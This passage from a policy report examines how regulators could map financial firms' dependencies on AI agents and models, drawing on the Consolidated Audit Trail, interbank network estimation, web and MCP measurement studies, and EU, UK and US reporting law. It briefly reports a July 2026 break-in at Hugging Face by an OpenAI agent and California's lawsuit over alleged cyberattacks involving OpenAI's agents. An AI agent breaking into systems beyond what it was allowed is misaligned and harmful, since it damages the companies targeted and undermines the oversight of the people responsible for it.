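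Anyone forecasting the volume of agents' calls would have even less evidence, and two scenarios that aren't absurd differ by a factor of about 65,000. If 10,000 firms each made as many calls as the insurer, they would produce 1.6 billion records a year, far fewer than the 13.8 billion events in Europe's derivatives reports for 2025. If a million agents each made 200 calls a minute around the clock, they would produce about 105 trillion records a year, or two-thirds of the CAT's 2024 volume.

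### Who pays for the CAT, and who runs it?

The CAT's overruns also had a political cause. The SEC decided much of what the system had to do, but the exchanges and FINRA had to run and fund it. According to FINRA, each of the governing committee's 28 members has one vote, and major decisions need 19. Four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the votes, so as few as two groups can block a major decision. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees off-exchange trading, which makes up more than 40% of share trading.

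The exchanges and FINRA had paid the full cost since 2012, according to the website of the CAT NMS Plan, the agreement under which they run the system. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that charged them a third of the cost and brokers two-thirds. The model let the exchanges pass their third on to brokers.

On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out that model. It held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass on their share, and had relied on a 2016 economic analysis even though actual costs were much higher. Sidley notes that the original framework split the costs partly to give the exchanges a reason to keep them down. The court did not rule on whether the CAT itself was lawful.

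The company that runs the CAT stopped sending brokers monthly invoices that November. It also warned that its members might not lend it more money once its reserve ran out, according to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). The March 2026 order approved a temporary replacement funding model, under which the company cannot bill brokers after 31 March 2028. It splits the CAT's costs for each trade evenly among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains.

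In April 2026 the SEC published its concept release, asking for views on almost every part of the system and on whether to replace it. On 20 November it proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data straight to the SEC or a company it appoints (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment.

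Groups that seldom agree about the CAT support the proposal. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that FINRA, the exchange groups Nasdaq and Cboe, and the trading firm Citadel had all backed funding from Congress. SIFMA, which represents securities firms, welcomed the plan in Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). In its earlier *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA had blamed flaws in the CAT's funding and governance for "insular decision making" and cost overruns.

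A regulator planning a database of agents' calls could avoid much of this by paying for the system from the start. It would then have to weigh each extra field against its own budget. But a legislature could cut the money in a bad year, when the regulator might need the data most.

### What the extra detail makes possible

FINRA says the CAT has strengthened the detection of fraud, insider trading and market manipulation. FINRA also uses the data to decide what to examine at each broker, so it has to request less information. FINRA isn't neutral, since one of its subsidiaries operates the system, but some of its investigations clearly need this level of detail.

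In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders to move the price, then cancels them before anyone can accept them. A record of completed trades would show only the trader's small, profitable purchase. The evidence is in the cancelled orders, which may have gone through a different broker or exchange.

The critics mostly want a smaller system. In comments the SEC quotes, SIFMA calls the CAT's database and reporting specifications "unnecessarily large and complex" and wants them limited to essential transactions, errors and fields. A group of trading firms wants to end the double reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges. The American Securities Association, which represents other financial firms, objects mainly to the collection of investors' personal data. The SEC has already removed names and addresses from the system.

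The spoofing example is a good argument for keeping cancelled orders, but it doesn't apply well to a dependency map. A spoofer's cancelled orders matter because of their exact sequence. A supervisor dealing with M1's faulty update mainly needs to know which firms rely on M1, and the ten-thousandth call to the model adds almost nothing to that answer.

### What totals hide

Totals cost much less to collect than records of every interaction. Each firm could report what share of its agents' calls went to each model provider, much as firms already do in surveys. A regulator could add up the answers and watch for a provider whose share was growing.

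Suppose ten firms each make 1,000 model calls a month. Five firms call provider A, and the other five call provider B. In one possible network, the firms depend on nothing else. In another, the five firms that use B also need a tool for every task, and that tool runs on A.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' calls to A's models | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Firms' calls to B's models | 5,000 | 5,000 |
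| Firms that stop if A fails | 5 | 10 |
| Firms that stop if B fails | 5 | 5 |

The firms' totals are identical, and both markets look evenly split. Asking A for its own total would help a little, because the tool's calls would raise it above 5,000. But the regulator couldn't tell whether those extra calls came from a tool that five firms need or from an unrelated company's chatbot.

US investigators already have similar totals from clearing houses, whose daily reports include the number and volume of each member's trades. According to the SEC, investigators typically use these reports only as a starting point for deciding whom to contact for details. This is useful, but it wouldn't help with the ten firms, because their totals give investigators no reason to contact anyone.

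### Can a regulator rebuild the network from totals?

Bank supervisors have long had a similar problem. A bank's accounts give the total it has lent to other banks and borrowed from them, but often not the amount for each pair. Economists commonly fill the gap with the maximum-entropy method, which spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow. If *p* is the share of all lending that goes from one particular bank to another, the method chooses the shares that make −Σ *p* ln *p* as large as possible while matching every bank's known totals. When lenders and borrowers are separate groups, the answer is simple:

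loan = lender's total × borrower's total ÷ all lending

Suppose banks 1 and 2 each lend €100 million, and banks 3 and 4 each borrow €100 million. The method estimates that each lender has lent each borrower €50 million (100 × 100 ÷ 200). In reality, bank 1 has lent its full €100 million to bank 3, and bank 2 has lent its full €100 million to bank 4. Bank 3 collapses and repays nothing. A lender fails if its loss is larger than its capital, the money it has available to absorb losses.

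| Capital of each lender | Lenders predicted to fail | Lenders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| €60 million | 0: each loses €50 million | 1: bank 1 loses €100 million |
| €40 million | 2: each loses €50 million | 1: bank 1 loses €100 million |

Maximum-entropy estimates can split a loss that would make one bank fail into smaller losses at two banks. This underestimates contagion if both banks have enough capital to survive, and overestimates it if both fail. *Assessing financial contagion in the interbank market* (Mistrulli, 2011) compares these estimates with the actual loans between Italian banks and finds both errors. The method usually underestimated contagion, but it could overestimate it depending on the pattern of loans, banks' capital and how much lenders recovered from a failed bank.

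Kartik Anand, Ben Craig and Goetz von Peter (2015) tried the opposite assumption in *Filling in the Blanks*. Their method looks for a network with as few links as possible, since banks don't maintain relationships with every other bank. In stress tests, this method overestimated contagion and maximum entropy underestimated it, so they suggested using the two results as a range. *The missing links* (Anand and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods on data from 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions. The best method depended on whether the researchers scored the links or the amounts.

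These methods would work less well for agents than for banks. Every euro that one bank lends to another is a euro the other has borrowed, so total lending should equal total borrowing. But the insurer's 40 calls to the repair-estimate tool have no fixed relationship to the number of calls the tool makes to M1. In the ten-firm example, maximum entropy applied to the market totals would give every firm an even split between A and B, which is wrong in both networks. An estimated network might still be good enough for a rough stress test, but a supervisor couldn't use it to decide which firms to warn.

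### A threshold for contagion

The pattern of links may also determine whether a failure spreads widely. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that contagion among agents has a percolation threshold, which depends on the graph of their dependencies. Below this threshold, a failure dies out after reaching a few agents, but above it the failure can spread through much of the network. Both are economists at the US Federal Reserve, writing in a personal capacity.

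A standard result for large random networks shows why totals can't locate this threshold. Write *k* for the number of links an agent has, and suppose that a failure passes along each link with the same probability. The failure can spread widely if that probability is above:

average of *k* ÷ (average of *k*² − average of *k*)

Two networks can have the same number of agents and links but different thresholds. In the first, every agent has four links, so the threshold is 4 ÷ (16 − 4), or 33%. In the second, 90% of agents have two links and the other 10% have 22. The average is still four links, but the average of *k*² rises from 16 to 52, so the threshold drops to 4 ÷ (52 − 4), or about 8%. A failure with a 20% chance of passing along each link would die out in the first network but could spread widely in the second.

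Real dependencies are more complicated than this formula, which lets a failure pass in either direction. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and leave fitting the model to real data as an open problem. Fitting it would require collecting the links. Their main conclusion is that monitoring can't remove the risk created by a shared model, and that only limiting dependence on it beforehand can. If so, a map would not be enough, but a regulator could hardly limit that dependence without knowing where it was.

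### Between every call and a total

A regulator has several options between these extremes, and US securities rules offer precedents for some of them.

The regulator could collect a small random share of the records, but companies would have to sample the same tasks for the records to form complete chains. Suppose a task passes through three companies that each keep 1% of their records. If they choose independently, the chance that all three keep the records of that task is one in a million. If they all choose using the task's shared trace code, it is one in a hundred. Even then, a 1% sample of the insurer's claims in March would have only a 33% chance of including a claim that used the repair-estimate tool.

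The SEC requires anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a month, to register as a large trader. The trader gets a number and gives it to all its brokers, so the SEC can add up its trading across them. A similar rule that made the insurer report only links with at least 1,000 calls a month would remove the repair-estimate tool from the map. It would be better to apply the threshold to the supplier's total calls. If 500 insurers each call the tool 40 times a month, its operator handles 20,000 calls and would have to report.

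Each firm could report only its merged links and the number of calls on each, without the contents of the calls. The insurer would then report seven entries for March. If tool operators did the same, regulators could tell the two ten-firm networks apart, but they couldn't find out what happened in one claim.

**Detail on request.** US brokers have long supplied trade records when investigators ask for them, first on blue paper forms and since the late 1980s electronically. The records use a standard format but cover only completed trades, so they are little use against spoofing, which involves placing orders and cancelling them before they trade. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) now partly works this way too. It uses a code to link each customer's trades across brokers, but an investigator who needs the customer's name has to ask a broker.

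The table applies these options to the insurer's claims agent in March. Every "yes" for the path to M1 assumes that the tool's operator reports too.

| What the regulator collects | Insurer's report for March | Path to M1? | Details of one claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 13,500 records | Yes | Yes |
| Share of model calls by provider | One line: 100% to M2's provider | No | No |
| 1% of claims | About 135 records | 33% chance | Only if the claim is in the sample |
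| Links with at least 1,000 calls | 3 links | No | No |
| All links | 7 links | Yes | No |
| All links, with detail on request | 7 links, then records of chosen claims | Yes | Yes, if the insurer kept them |

The last option gives a supervisor most of the information that full collection would, with a small fraction of the data. The supervisor can use the links to identify which firm to ask, then get the rest from that firm's own records. If firms had to answer within six days, investigators would wait no longer than they do for the CAT's corrected data.

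This approach relies on firms keeping honest records in the meantime. The regulator would have to set a format and a minimum storage period before anything went wrong. It could also require each firm to submit a daily hash of its stored records, which would be 31 short codes for March. If the insurer later changed or deleted a record, its records would no longer match the submitted hash. This wouldn't catch a call that the insurer never recorded.

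Collecting every event still makes sense where the harm depends on the exact sequence of many firms' actions, as it does in share trading. When an agent trades US shares through a broker, the broker already has to report the agent's orders to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

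## How much can be mapped from outside, without compulsory reporting?

For years, researchers have mapped the dependencies of websites without asking the owners for information. Owners have to make public whatever a browser needs to load a page, and a program can collect that information from thousands of sites. Agents leave fewer public traces, but outsiders have still mapped some of AI's dependencies, and outages have revealed some links that nobody had disclosed.

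### How to map the web

In October 2016, attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that ran part of the domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into the numerical address of a server. Twitter, which used Dyn, became unreachable. So did Pinterest, which used Fastly, a content delivery network that relied on Dyn. Such networks keep copies of a site's files on servers near its visitors.

Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, looked for chains like this behind the 100,000 most popular websites. In simplified form, their method works like this:

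1. Ask the DNS which servers answer for the site's name, and check whether they belong to the site's owner or to another company.
2. Open the home page in an automated browser and note where the site's own files come from. An alias such as customer-1234.example-CDN-company.net reveals the content delivery network.
3. Read the site's security certificate. It names the certificate authority that issued it and the address where a browser can check that it is still valid.
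4. Repeat the checks on the delivery networks and certificate authorities themselves.

The last step finds the indirect dependencies. Working out whether a website and its supplier have the same owner is hard. For example, youtube.com uses DNS servers at google.com, so a program that only compared names would count Google as an outside supplier, even though it owns YouTube. Kashaf and colleagues combined several clues and correctly classified all 100 sites in a random check, but they had to leave 18% of the websites out of the DNS analysis.

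The researchers found that 89% of the sites depended critically on at least one outside company, meaning that they had no backup for its service. DNSMadeEasy, a DNS company, was critical for only 1% of sites directly, but for 25% once the researchers counted sites that relied on it through DigiCert, the largest certificate authority. Tracing the certificate authorities' DNS suppliers mostly changed which companies looked important, and added only three sites to the number that depended on any outside company.

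The 25% figure probably overstates the danger, because most browsers load a page anyway if the certificate authority's server doesn't answer. A wrong answer can do more damage than no answer. In 2016 the authority GlobalSign mistakenly marked valid certificates as revoked, which blocked access to sites including Dropbox and the Guardian, and the problem lasted over a week. M1's trouble with decimal commas is also a case of wrong answers.

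Web measurement has since become more systematic. In *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (2025), Habib, Ruth and colleagues developed statistical tools for comparing dependence in 150 countries. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that results vary with where a scan appears to come from, but that the web's heavy dependence on a few companies is visible from any location.

### Scanning tool servers

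The insurer's agent calls M2 from one server to another, without involving a visitor's browser. An outsider can look up a public tool server's address, but not who calls it or which model it runs on.

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to reach 179 addresses from two registries of tool servers. Of the 76 that answered, 65 (85.5%) were on the network of Cloudflare, a content delivery and security company. That high share may partly reflect the sample, since 56 of the 76 came from one hosting service, Smithery. If all 56 were on Cloudflare's network, only nine of the other 20 were. Outsiders also couldn't see the tools on 63 of the 76 servers, including 53 of the 56 on Smithery, because those servers required a login before listing any.

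Sohail treated 29 remote servers as the official registry's complete set. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers of all kinds in the public registry in August 2026, and over a third of the version records gave a remote address. Sohail's scan is therefore weak evidence about the current registry.

Registry entries also go out of date quickly. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed what they advertised. About 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. The registry doesn't store the definitions of a server's tools, so it wouldn't show a change in what a tool does.

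Many servers listed in MCP registries and marketplaces don't work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tested 400 randomly chosen servers of a type that runs on the user's own machine. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 26.4% of the 14,280 servers in one marketplace were valid. A map built from these lists would include many tools that don't work, and it wouldn't show which firms use the working ones.

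### Public records of models and agents

For open-weight models, the best outside source is Hugging Face, where developers can tag a model with the one it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these tags to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 contains 147 models over five generations. If M1 were open-weight, a supervisor could use a tree like this to find a compressed copy with a different hash, as long as the copy's maker had tagged it.

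About a third of the models on Hugging Face have no descriptive page. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a method for inferring undeclared parent models, but tests it on only five family trees of at most nine models each. Closed models don't appear on Hugging Face, and a family tree doesn't show which firms run the models in it.

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from the agents instead. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, they filled in 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, mostly from public documents, and found that nearly all the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, most often those on safety and on how the agent interacts with other systems, which a map would need. When they asked the companies for corrections, only four of the 30 replied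 with substantive comments. The index leaves out agents built for internal use and agents that do only one kind of job, so it would exclude the insurer's claims agent for both reasons.

Usage data can show how much work a model does. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) draws on records from the model-routing company OpenRouter covering 380.8 trillion tokens. The average account sent 79.4% of its tokens to a single model. That suggests heavy reliance, but OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the figure may reflect preference more than need. The records also leave out firms that buy directly from a developer.

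### What companies publish about each other

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to map the organisations behind AI. Its software starts from 36 model providers and searches Google for news of the providers' deals, month by month from November 2022. A language model then reads each page and records who supplies, funds or works with whom. By the end of October 2026, the filtered map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. A continuing relationship counts as a new link in each month that a document mentions it.

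The map can show dependencies beyond the first supplier. One entry describes ByteDance as using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, much as the retailer uses M1 through V. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random entries by hand and confirmed 45. They could not check four others because of problems such as missing pages, and the last one listed an established deal as proposed. This is good accuracy for an automated method, but the check couldn't reveal links that the search had missed.

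The number of documents that mention a link is a poor guide to its importance. About 80% of the links appear in only one document, while the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, which wasn't a dependency, appears in 35. The map is also skewed towards large companies and English-language news, so it would probably miss the small firm behind the repair-estimate tool.

Company filings can correct some of the optimism in press releases. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on an early version of the project, Cen (2025) reported that companies disclose different things about the same relationship in filings and in press releases. Confidentiality clauses keep many other details out of both. A small private vendor such as V may not have to file anything with a securities regulator.

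Privacy notices are a less obvious source and may be a better one for small vendors. Under EU data protection law, a company that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before passing the data to another company, so many software vendors publish a list of these other companies, known as subprocessors. If V sends shoppers' names and orders to M1's provider, the provider should be on V's list. The list would name the company but usually not the model, and it would omit any model that V had downloaded and ran itself. No one appears to have built a large public map of AI dependencies from these lists, although collecting them would take fairly little effort.

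### When a provider fails

On 12 June 2025, a software error in the system that authorises requests to Google Cloud spread through the company's data centres. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that the outage lasted seven hours and affected more than 70 services in over 40 regions. Part of Cloudflare also failed. Its Workers KV service, which stores data such as settings for other programs, relied partly on an outside cloud company, according to BTW Media's account of Cloudflare's report on the outage.

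Many other Cloudflare products depended on Workers KV, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers. A firm could have run its agent on Cloudflare to avoid depending on Google and still have lost the agent when Google Cloud failed.

A web scan would have found a site's link to Cloudflare but not the storage behind it, because requests for that storage never pass through a visitor's browser. A European bank's register could have listed Google as a subcontractor, but only if the bank had learned of the arrangement and judged that it underpinned a critical function. No public register seems to have recorded the link between Cloudflare and Google, even though Cloudflare sits in front of about 20% of the web, according to Quartz.

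An outage is also a natural experiment, since everything that depends on the failed provider loses it at the same time. Suppose a regulator monitors 200 AI tools, 40 of which declare that they use M1. On an ordinary afternoon, 2% of tools are down. When M1's provider fails, 36 of the 40 declared users stop working, and so do 19 of the other 160.

Chance would explain about three of those 19 failures (160 × 0.02). The other 16 or so tools are probably undeclared users of M1, but the regulator can't yet tell which ones they are. A second outage would help identify them, because an unrelated tool has only a 0.04% chance of being down both times (0.02 × 0.02). The four declared users that kept working probably have a backup, which is hard to learn from a list of suppliers.

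The method can mislead if the tools share another dependency. If M1's provider went down because its cloud company did, other customers of that cloud company would fail as well, whether or not they used M1. Regulators also have to wait for an outage, which may not come for months. The method also misses failures that don't stop any of the 200 tools, such as a model that keeps running but misreads invoices.

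### Records of incidents

Reports of past failures might show how problems spread from one company to another. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents from 2022 to 2026. Of these events, 184 caused actual harm, and the rest were mostly demonstrations and security flaws that researchers had reported. The registry's fields include the vendor, the kind of system, what triggered the event and whether the agent itself acted.

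Two of the registry's codes could help map dependencies. One marks hostile or compromised components, such as a tool server or a model. The other marks cascading failures, in which a fault spreads beyond its origin. This second code doesn't show that several firms were involved, because a fault that passes between two sessions of one firm's agent can count as cascading. The registry also has a field for the tools an agent could use, but its value is unknown in all 487 records.

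The registry also counts each event once, regardless of how many victims it had. If M1's faulty update hit 500 firms, it would count the same as one deleted database. Kumar and colleagues warn that their figures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Regulators could still use the records to test a map by checking whether it already had the links between companies that incidents crossed.

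### Could this replace reporting?

The table applies these sources to the three firms that depend on M1. It assumes that the insurer has rated repair estimates as non-critical, and that V and the tool's operator both send personal data to M1's provider.

| Link | In a European financial register? | Likely public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Bank → M1's provider | Yes | A press release, if the two companies want publicity |
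| Insurer → operator of the repair-estimate tool | Yes | None |
| Operator of the tool → M1's provider | No | The operator's list of subprocessors |
| Retailer → V | No | Perhaps a customer story on V's website |
| V → M1's provider | No | V's list of subprocessors |

An outsider would be unlikely to find the insurer's link to the tool, so public sources can't replace reporting. But they are most informative about links between suppliers, which Europe's registers cover least well. A supervisor could combine the insurer's link to the operator, taken from the register, with the operator's link to M1's provider, taken from the privacy notice. This would reveal the insurer's indirect dependence without any new reporting duty, but not which version of M1 the tool used or how much the insurer relied on it.

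Public sources can also help check what firms report. If researchers found 100 links between supervised firms and AI suppliers in public sources, and 70 of them appeared in the registers, the other 30 would be worth asking about. Some might have ended, and others might fall outside the reporting rules. The 70% reporting rate wouldn't be a fair estimate for links that leave no public trace, since a firm that announces a supplier in a press release has little reason to leave it out of a register.

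Public sources could get worse if supervisors use them regularly. A vendor that knows supervisors are reading its list of subprocessors might show it only to customers who log in, which would probably still satisfy data protection law. Supervisors should therefore save dated copies of the lists from the start. They would need these copies anyway to find out who relied on M1's provider on the day of a fault.

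## Who can legally be made to report?

To trace the insurer's claims agent to M1, a supervisor needs information from three companies: the insurer, the operator of the repair-estimate tool and M1's provider. Most laws give a supervisor power over one or two of these companies but not all three. Many also let the supervisor request information only about a particular problem. To map dependencies, a supervisor needs companies to report routinely, because it can't ask about links it doesn't know exist.

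Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that regulators question too few companies. A model's developer knows its weaknesses, the firm using it knows how it will be used, and commercial confidentiality stops each from telling the other. Reed and colleagues would keep the firm using the model mainly responsible but extend the rules to suppliers. Microsoft, one of those suppliers, funded the research.

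### EU financial law

Under DORA, national authorities can demand records from any financial firm they supervise. Firms must also send the authorities a yearly register of technology contracts, notice of planned contracts for critical functions, and reports of major incidents, without being asked.

The operator of the repair-estimate tool owes them much less. Under DORA, every technology contract a financial firm signs must require the supplier to cooperate with the firm's authorities. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also let the authorities inspect the supplier. A supervisor could use these clauses to ask the operator which model its tool runs on. If the operator refused, the supervisor would mainly have to pressure the insurer.

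The European authorities have direct powers over the 19 critical third-party providers. They can request documents, question staff and inspect premises. If a provider doesn't comply within 30 days, the authorities can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each further day, for at most six months. A provider with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion would pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total, which is 0.5% of its yearly turnover. A provider could therefore choose to pay the fines if keeping the information secret were worth more to it.

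These requests can cover a critical provider's subcontractors. The authorities can therefore learn about a subcontractor from the provider, but they can't compel the subcontractor to answer unless it is also on the list.

The authorities' draft rules on subcontracting would have made financial firms monitor the whole chain of subcontractors behind a critical service. In January 2025 the European Commission rejected that requirement because DORA had not given the authorities the power to write it. A duty to map agents' indirect dependencies could fail for the same reason unless the legislation itself provides for it.

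### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers every industry, so it could in principle apply to V and the retailer. But most of its record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, border control and credit scoring. The EU postponed these duties a few days before they were due to start in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

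From then on, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically. Its provider and the firm using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and an authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons. A company that supplies a tool for such a system must agree in writing to give the provider the information the provider needs to comply with the act. If the insurer's agent were high-risk, this requirement would be a useful way to get information from the operator of the repair-estimate tool.

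Registration in the EU's database of high-risk systems depends on the same classification, so in practice it should start on the same dates. An entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose and a short description of how it works. It does not record what the system does while running, such as which tools it calls.

None of the three agents in the example would be in the database. For insurance, the high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health policies, but not car claims. For banks, it covers credit scoring but leaves out fraud detection, and it doesn't mention refunds.

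The act is more useful for questioning M1's provider. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the office can demand only the information it needs to check whether the provider is complying with the act, and it would struggle to justify asking for a customer list on that ground.

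The 2026 amendments also let the office supervise certain AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model. That could include an agent that M1's provider sells, but not V's refund agent, which V built on another company's model.

### The UK's critical third parties

Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the UK finance ministry, HM Treasury, can designate a supplier for direct oversight if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Three regulators can then make rules for that supplier: the Bank of England, the FCA, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. They can demand information, enter premises with a warrant, and order the supplier to do "anything specified". As a last resort, they can ban financial firms from using it.

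In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, replied that an AI provider could qualify if its failure would threaten financial stability (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The government has designated the cloud companies but no dedicated AI developer:

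- On 13 July 2026 the first four designations took effect, for companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups.
- On 17 November the Treasury named five more: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to AI models, but a designation doesn't automatically cover every model a company sells, because the regulators oversee only the services that the financial system depends on. The committee welcomed the July designations and said the government may need to add specific AI firms as their use grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

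Within twelve months, each designated supplier must itself map the resources behind its services to finance, including "key nth-party providers", according to Mondaq's *Managing technology supply chains*. The Bank of England's *Final CTP rule instrument* defines these as companies in the supplier's supply chain that are essential to delivering the service. For the four cloud companies, the deadline is 13 July 2027. Suppliers must also submit yearly self-assessments.

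A cloud company's map will show what the company relies on. If Cloudflare had been a designated supplier, for example, its map might have revealed its dependence on Google before the 2025 outage. But the map won't show which firms rely on M1 through somebody else's tool, because those firms are on the customers' side of the chain.

The regulators' power to demand information covers the designated supplier, its corporate group, the people who control it, and its staff and agents, but not ordinary subcontractors. Section 165A of the act separately lets the PRA question any company that provides a service to a financial firm, even if the Treasury hasn't designated that company. The PRA can do this only if it believes that the service, or its failure, would seriously threaten financial stability. It would struggle to argue this about a tool the insurer uses for one claim in fifty.

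### What UK firms will have to report

From 18 March 2027, UK financial firms must submit a yearly register of "material" third-party arrangements and give notice before starting one or significantly changing it. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) explains that each firm judges for itself which arrangements are material. Advance notice suits agents better than a yearly register alone, but only if the firm knows about the change. The bank can't report an update to M1 if the provider doesn't tell the bank about it.

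Firms must also report serious incidents, normally within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets the threshold. For an insurer, the incident must pose a risk to the firm's soundness, its policyholders or the stability of the financial sector. If a tool produced repair estimates that were ten times too high on a few dozen of an insurer's claims, the error might not meet that threshold. If the same thing happened at forty insurers using the tool, there might still be no reports, even though the combined losses would be large.

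Some firms told the PRA that the rules would cost more than it had estimated, and pointed to their much higher costs under DORA. The PRA replied that nobody had given it new figures. But it cut the number of fields and agreed on a shared template with the other UK regulators, so adding a few questions about AI models to the register would cost little.

### The United States

Congress created the Office of Financial Research in 2010, after the crisis, to collect the data regulators had lacked. The office can subpoena data from a financial company if its director has consulted the company's main regulator and found in writing that the office needs the data. It can also require regular reports, and a rule it adopted in 2024 makes large dealers report daily on certain short-term loans secured by bonds. The office could probably demand the bank's list of AI suppliers, but it can subpoena only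 financial companies, which excludes M1's provider and V.

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, if a bank hires another company to perform certain services, regulators can also examine that work as if the bank were doing it. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. US banks therefore already have a standing duty to report the companies they hire directly for these services.

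The act was written for companies that sorted cheques and calculated interest. It covers bookkeeping, statistical work and "similar functions", and regulators have long applied it to computer services. A model provider could still argue that a general-purpose model isn't a banking service. The act also doesn't cover the retailer. Nor does it cover the insurer, because the states supervise insurance.

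The US government briefly required AI developers to report to it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report on training, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring quarterly reports. The reports would have identified the biggest models but not the firms that relied on them.

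Two states have since passed reporting laws:

- **California:** Since January 2026, developers of the most heavily trained models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The largest must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of these models.
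- **New York:** From January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

These laws define incidents mainly by their potential for catastrophic harm, so a model misreading decimal commas would almost certainly not count. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, which leaves their future uncertain.

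There still doesn't appear to be a general federal duty to report on AI agents or their dependencies, but regulators are questioning banks case by case. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other top regulators have been asking banks about advanced AI, including whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The answers may help each bank's supervisor, but they are hard to combine into a map without a common format.

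A lawsuit can also force a company to produce records. Blycha and colleagues note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents relevant to that claim, but only after the harm has happened.

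### Can a regulator demand everything, all the time?

US companies could challenge ongoing collection of their records under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Courts usually let an agency demand business records if it has the authority to investigate, the demand is specific enough, and the records are relevant. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Morton Salt* in 1950. The test is harder to meet when an agency demands every company's records each month without suspecting any of them.

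In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring home-rental sites such as Airbnb to hand over monthly records of all their hosts in the city. A federal judge blocked the law in January 2019, before it took effect, finding that such a sweeping demand probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The city later agreed to a narrower version.

The best reply is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions to the government, even without suspicion of a particular customer. Banks were already closely regulated, the reports covered a defined kind of transaction, and Congress had clearly authorised them. A duty to report the bank's links to AI models has a similar basis. Applying it to the retailer would be riskier, because shops have no comparable history of supervision.

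A second objection is that compulsory reports are compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. The name of a model and the date a firm started using it are facts, so a short report of them should be much easier to defend than an essay on an agent's risks.

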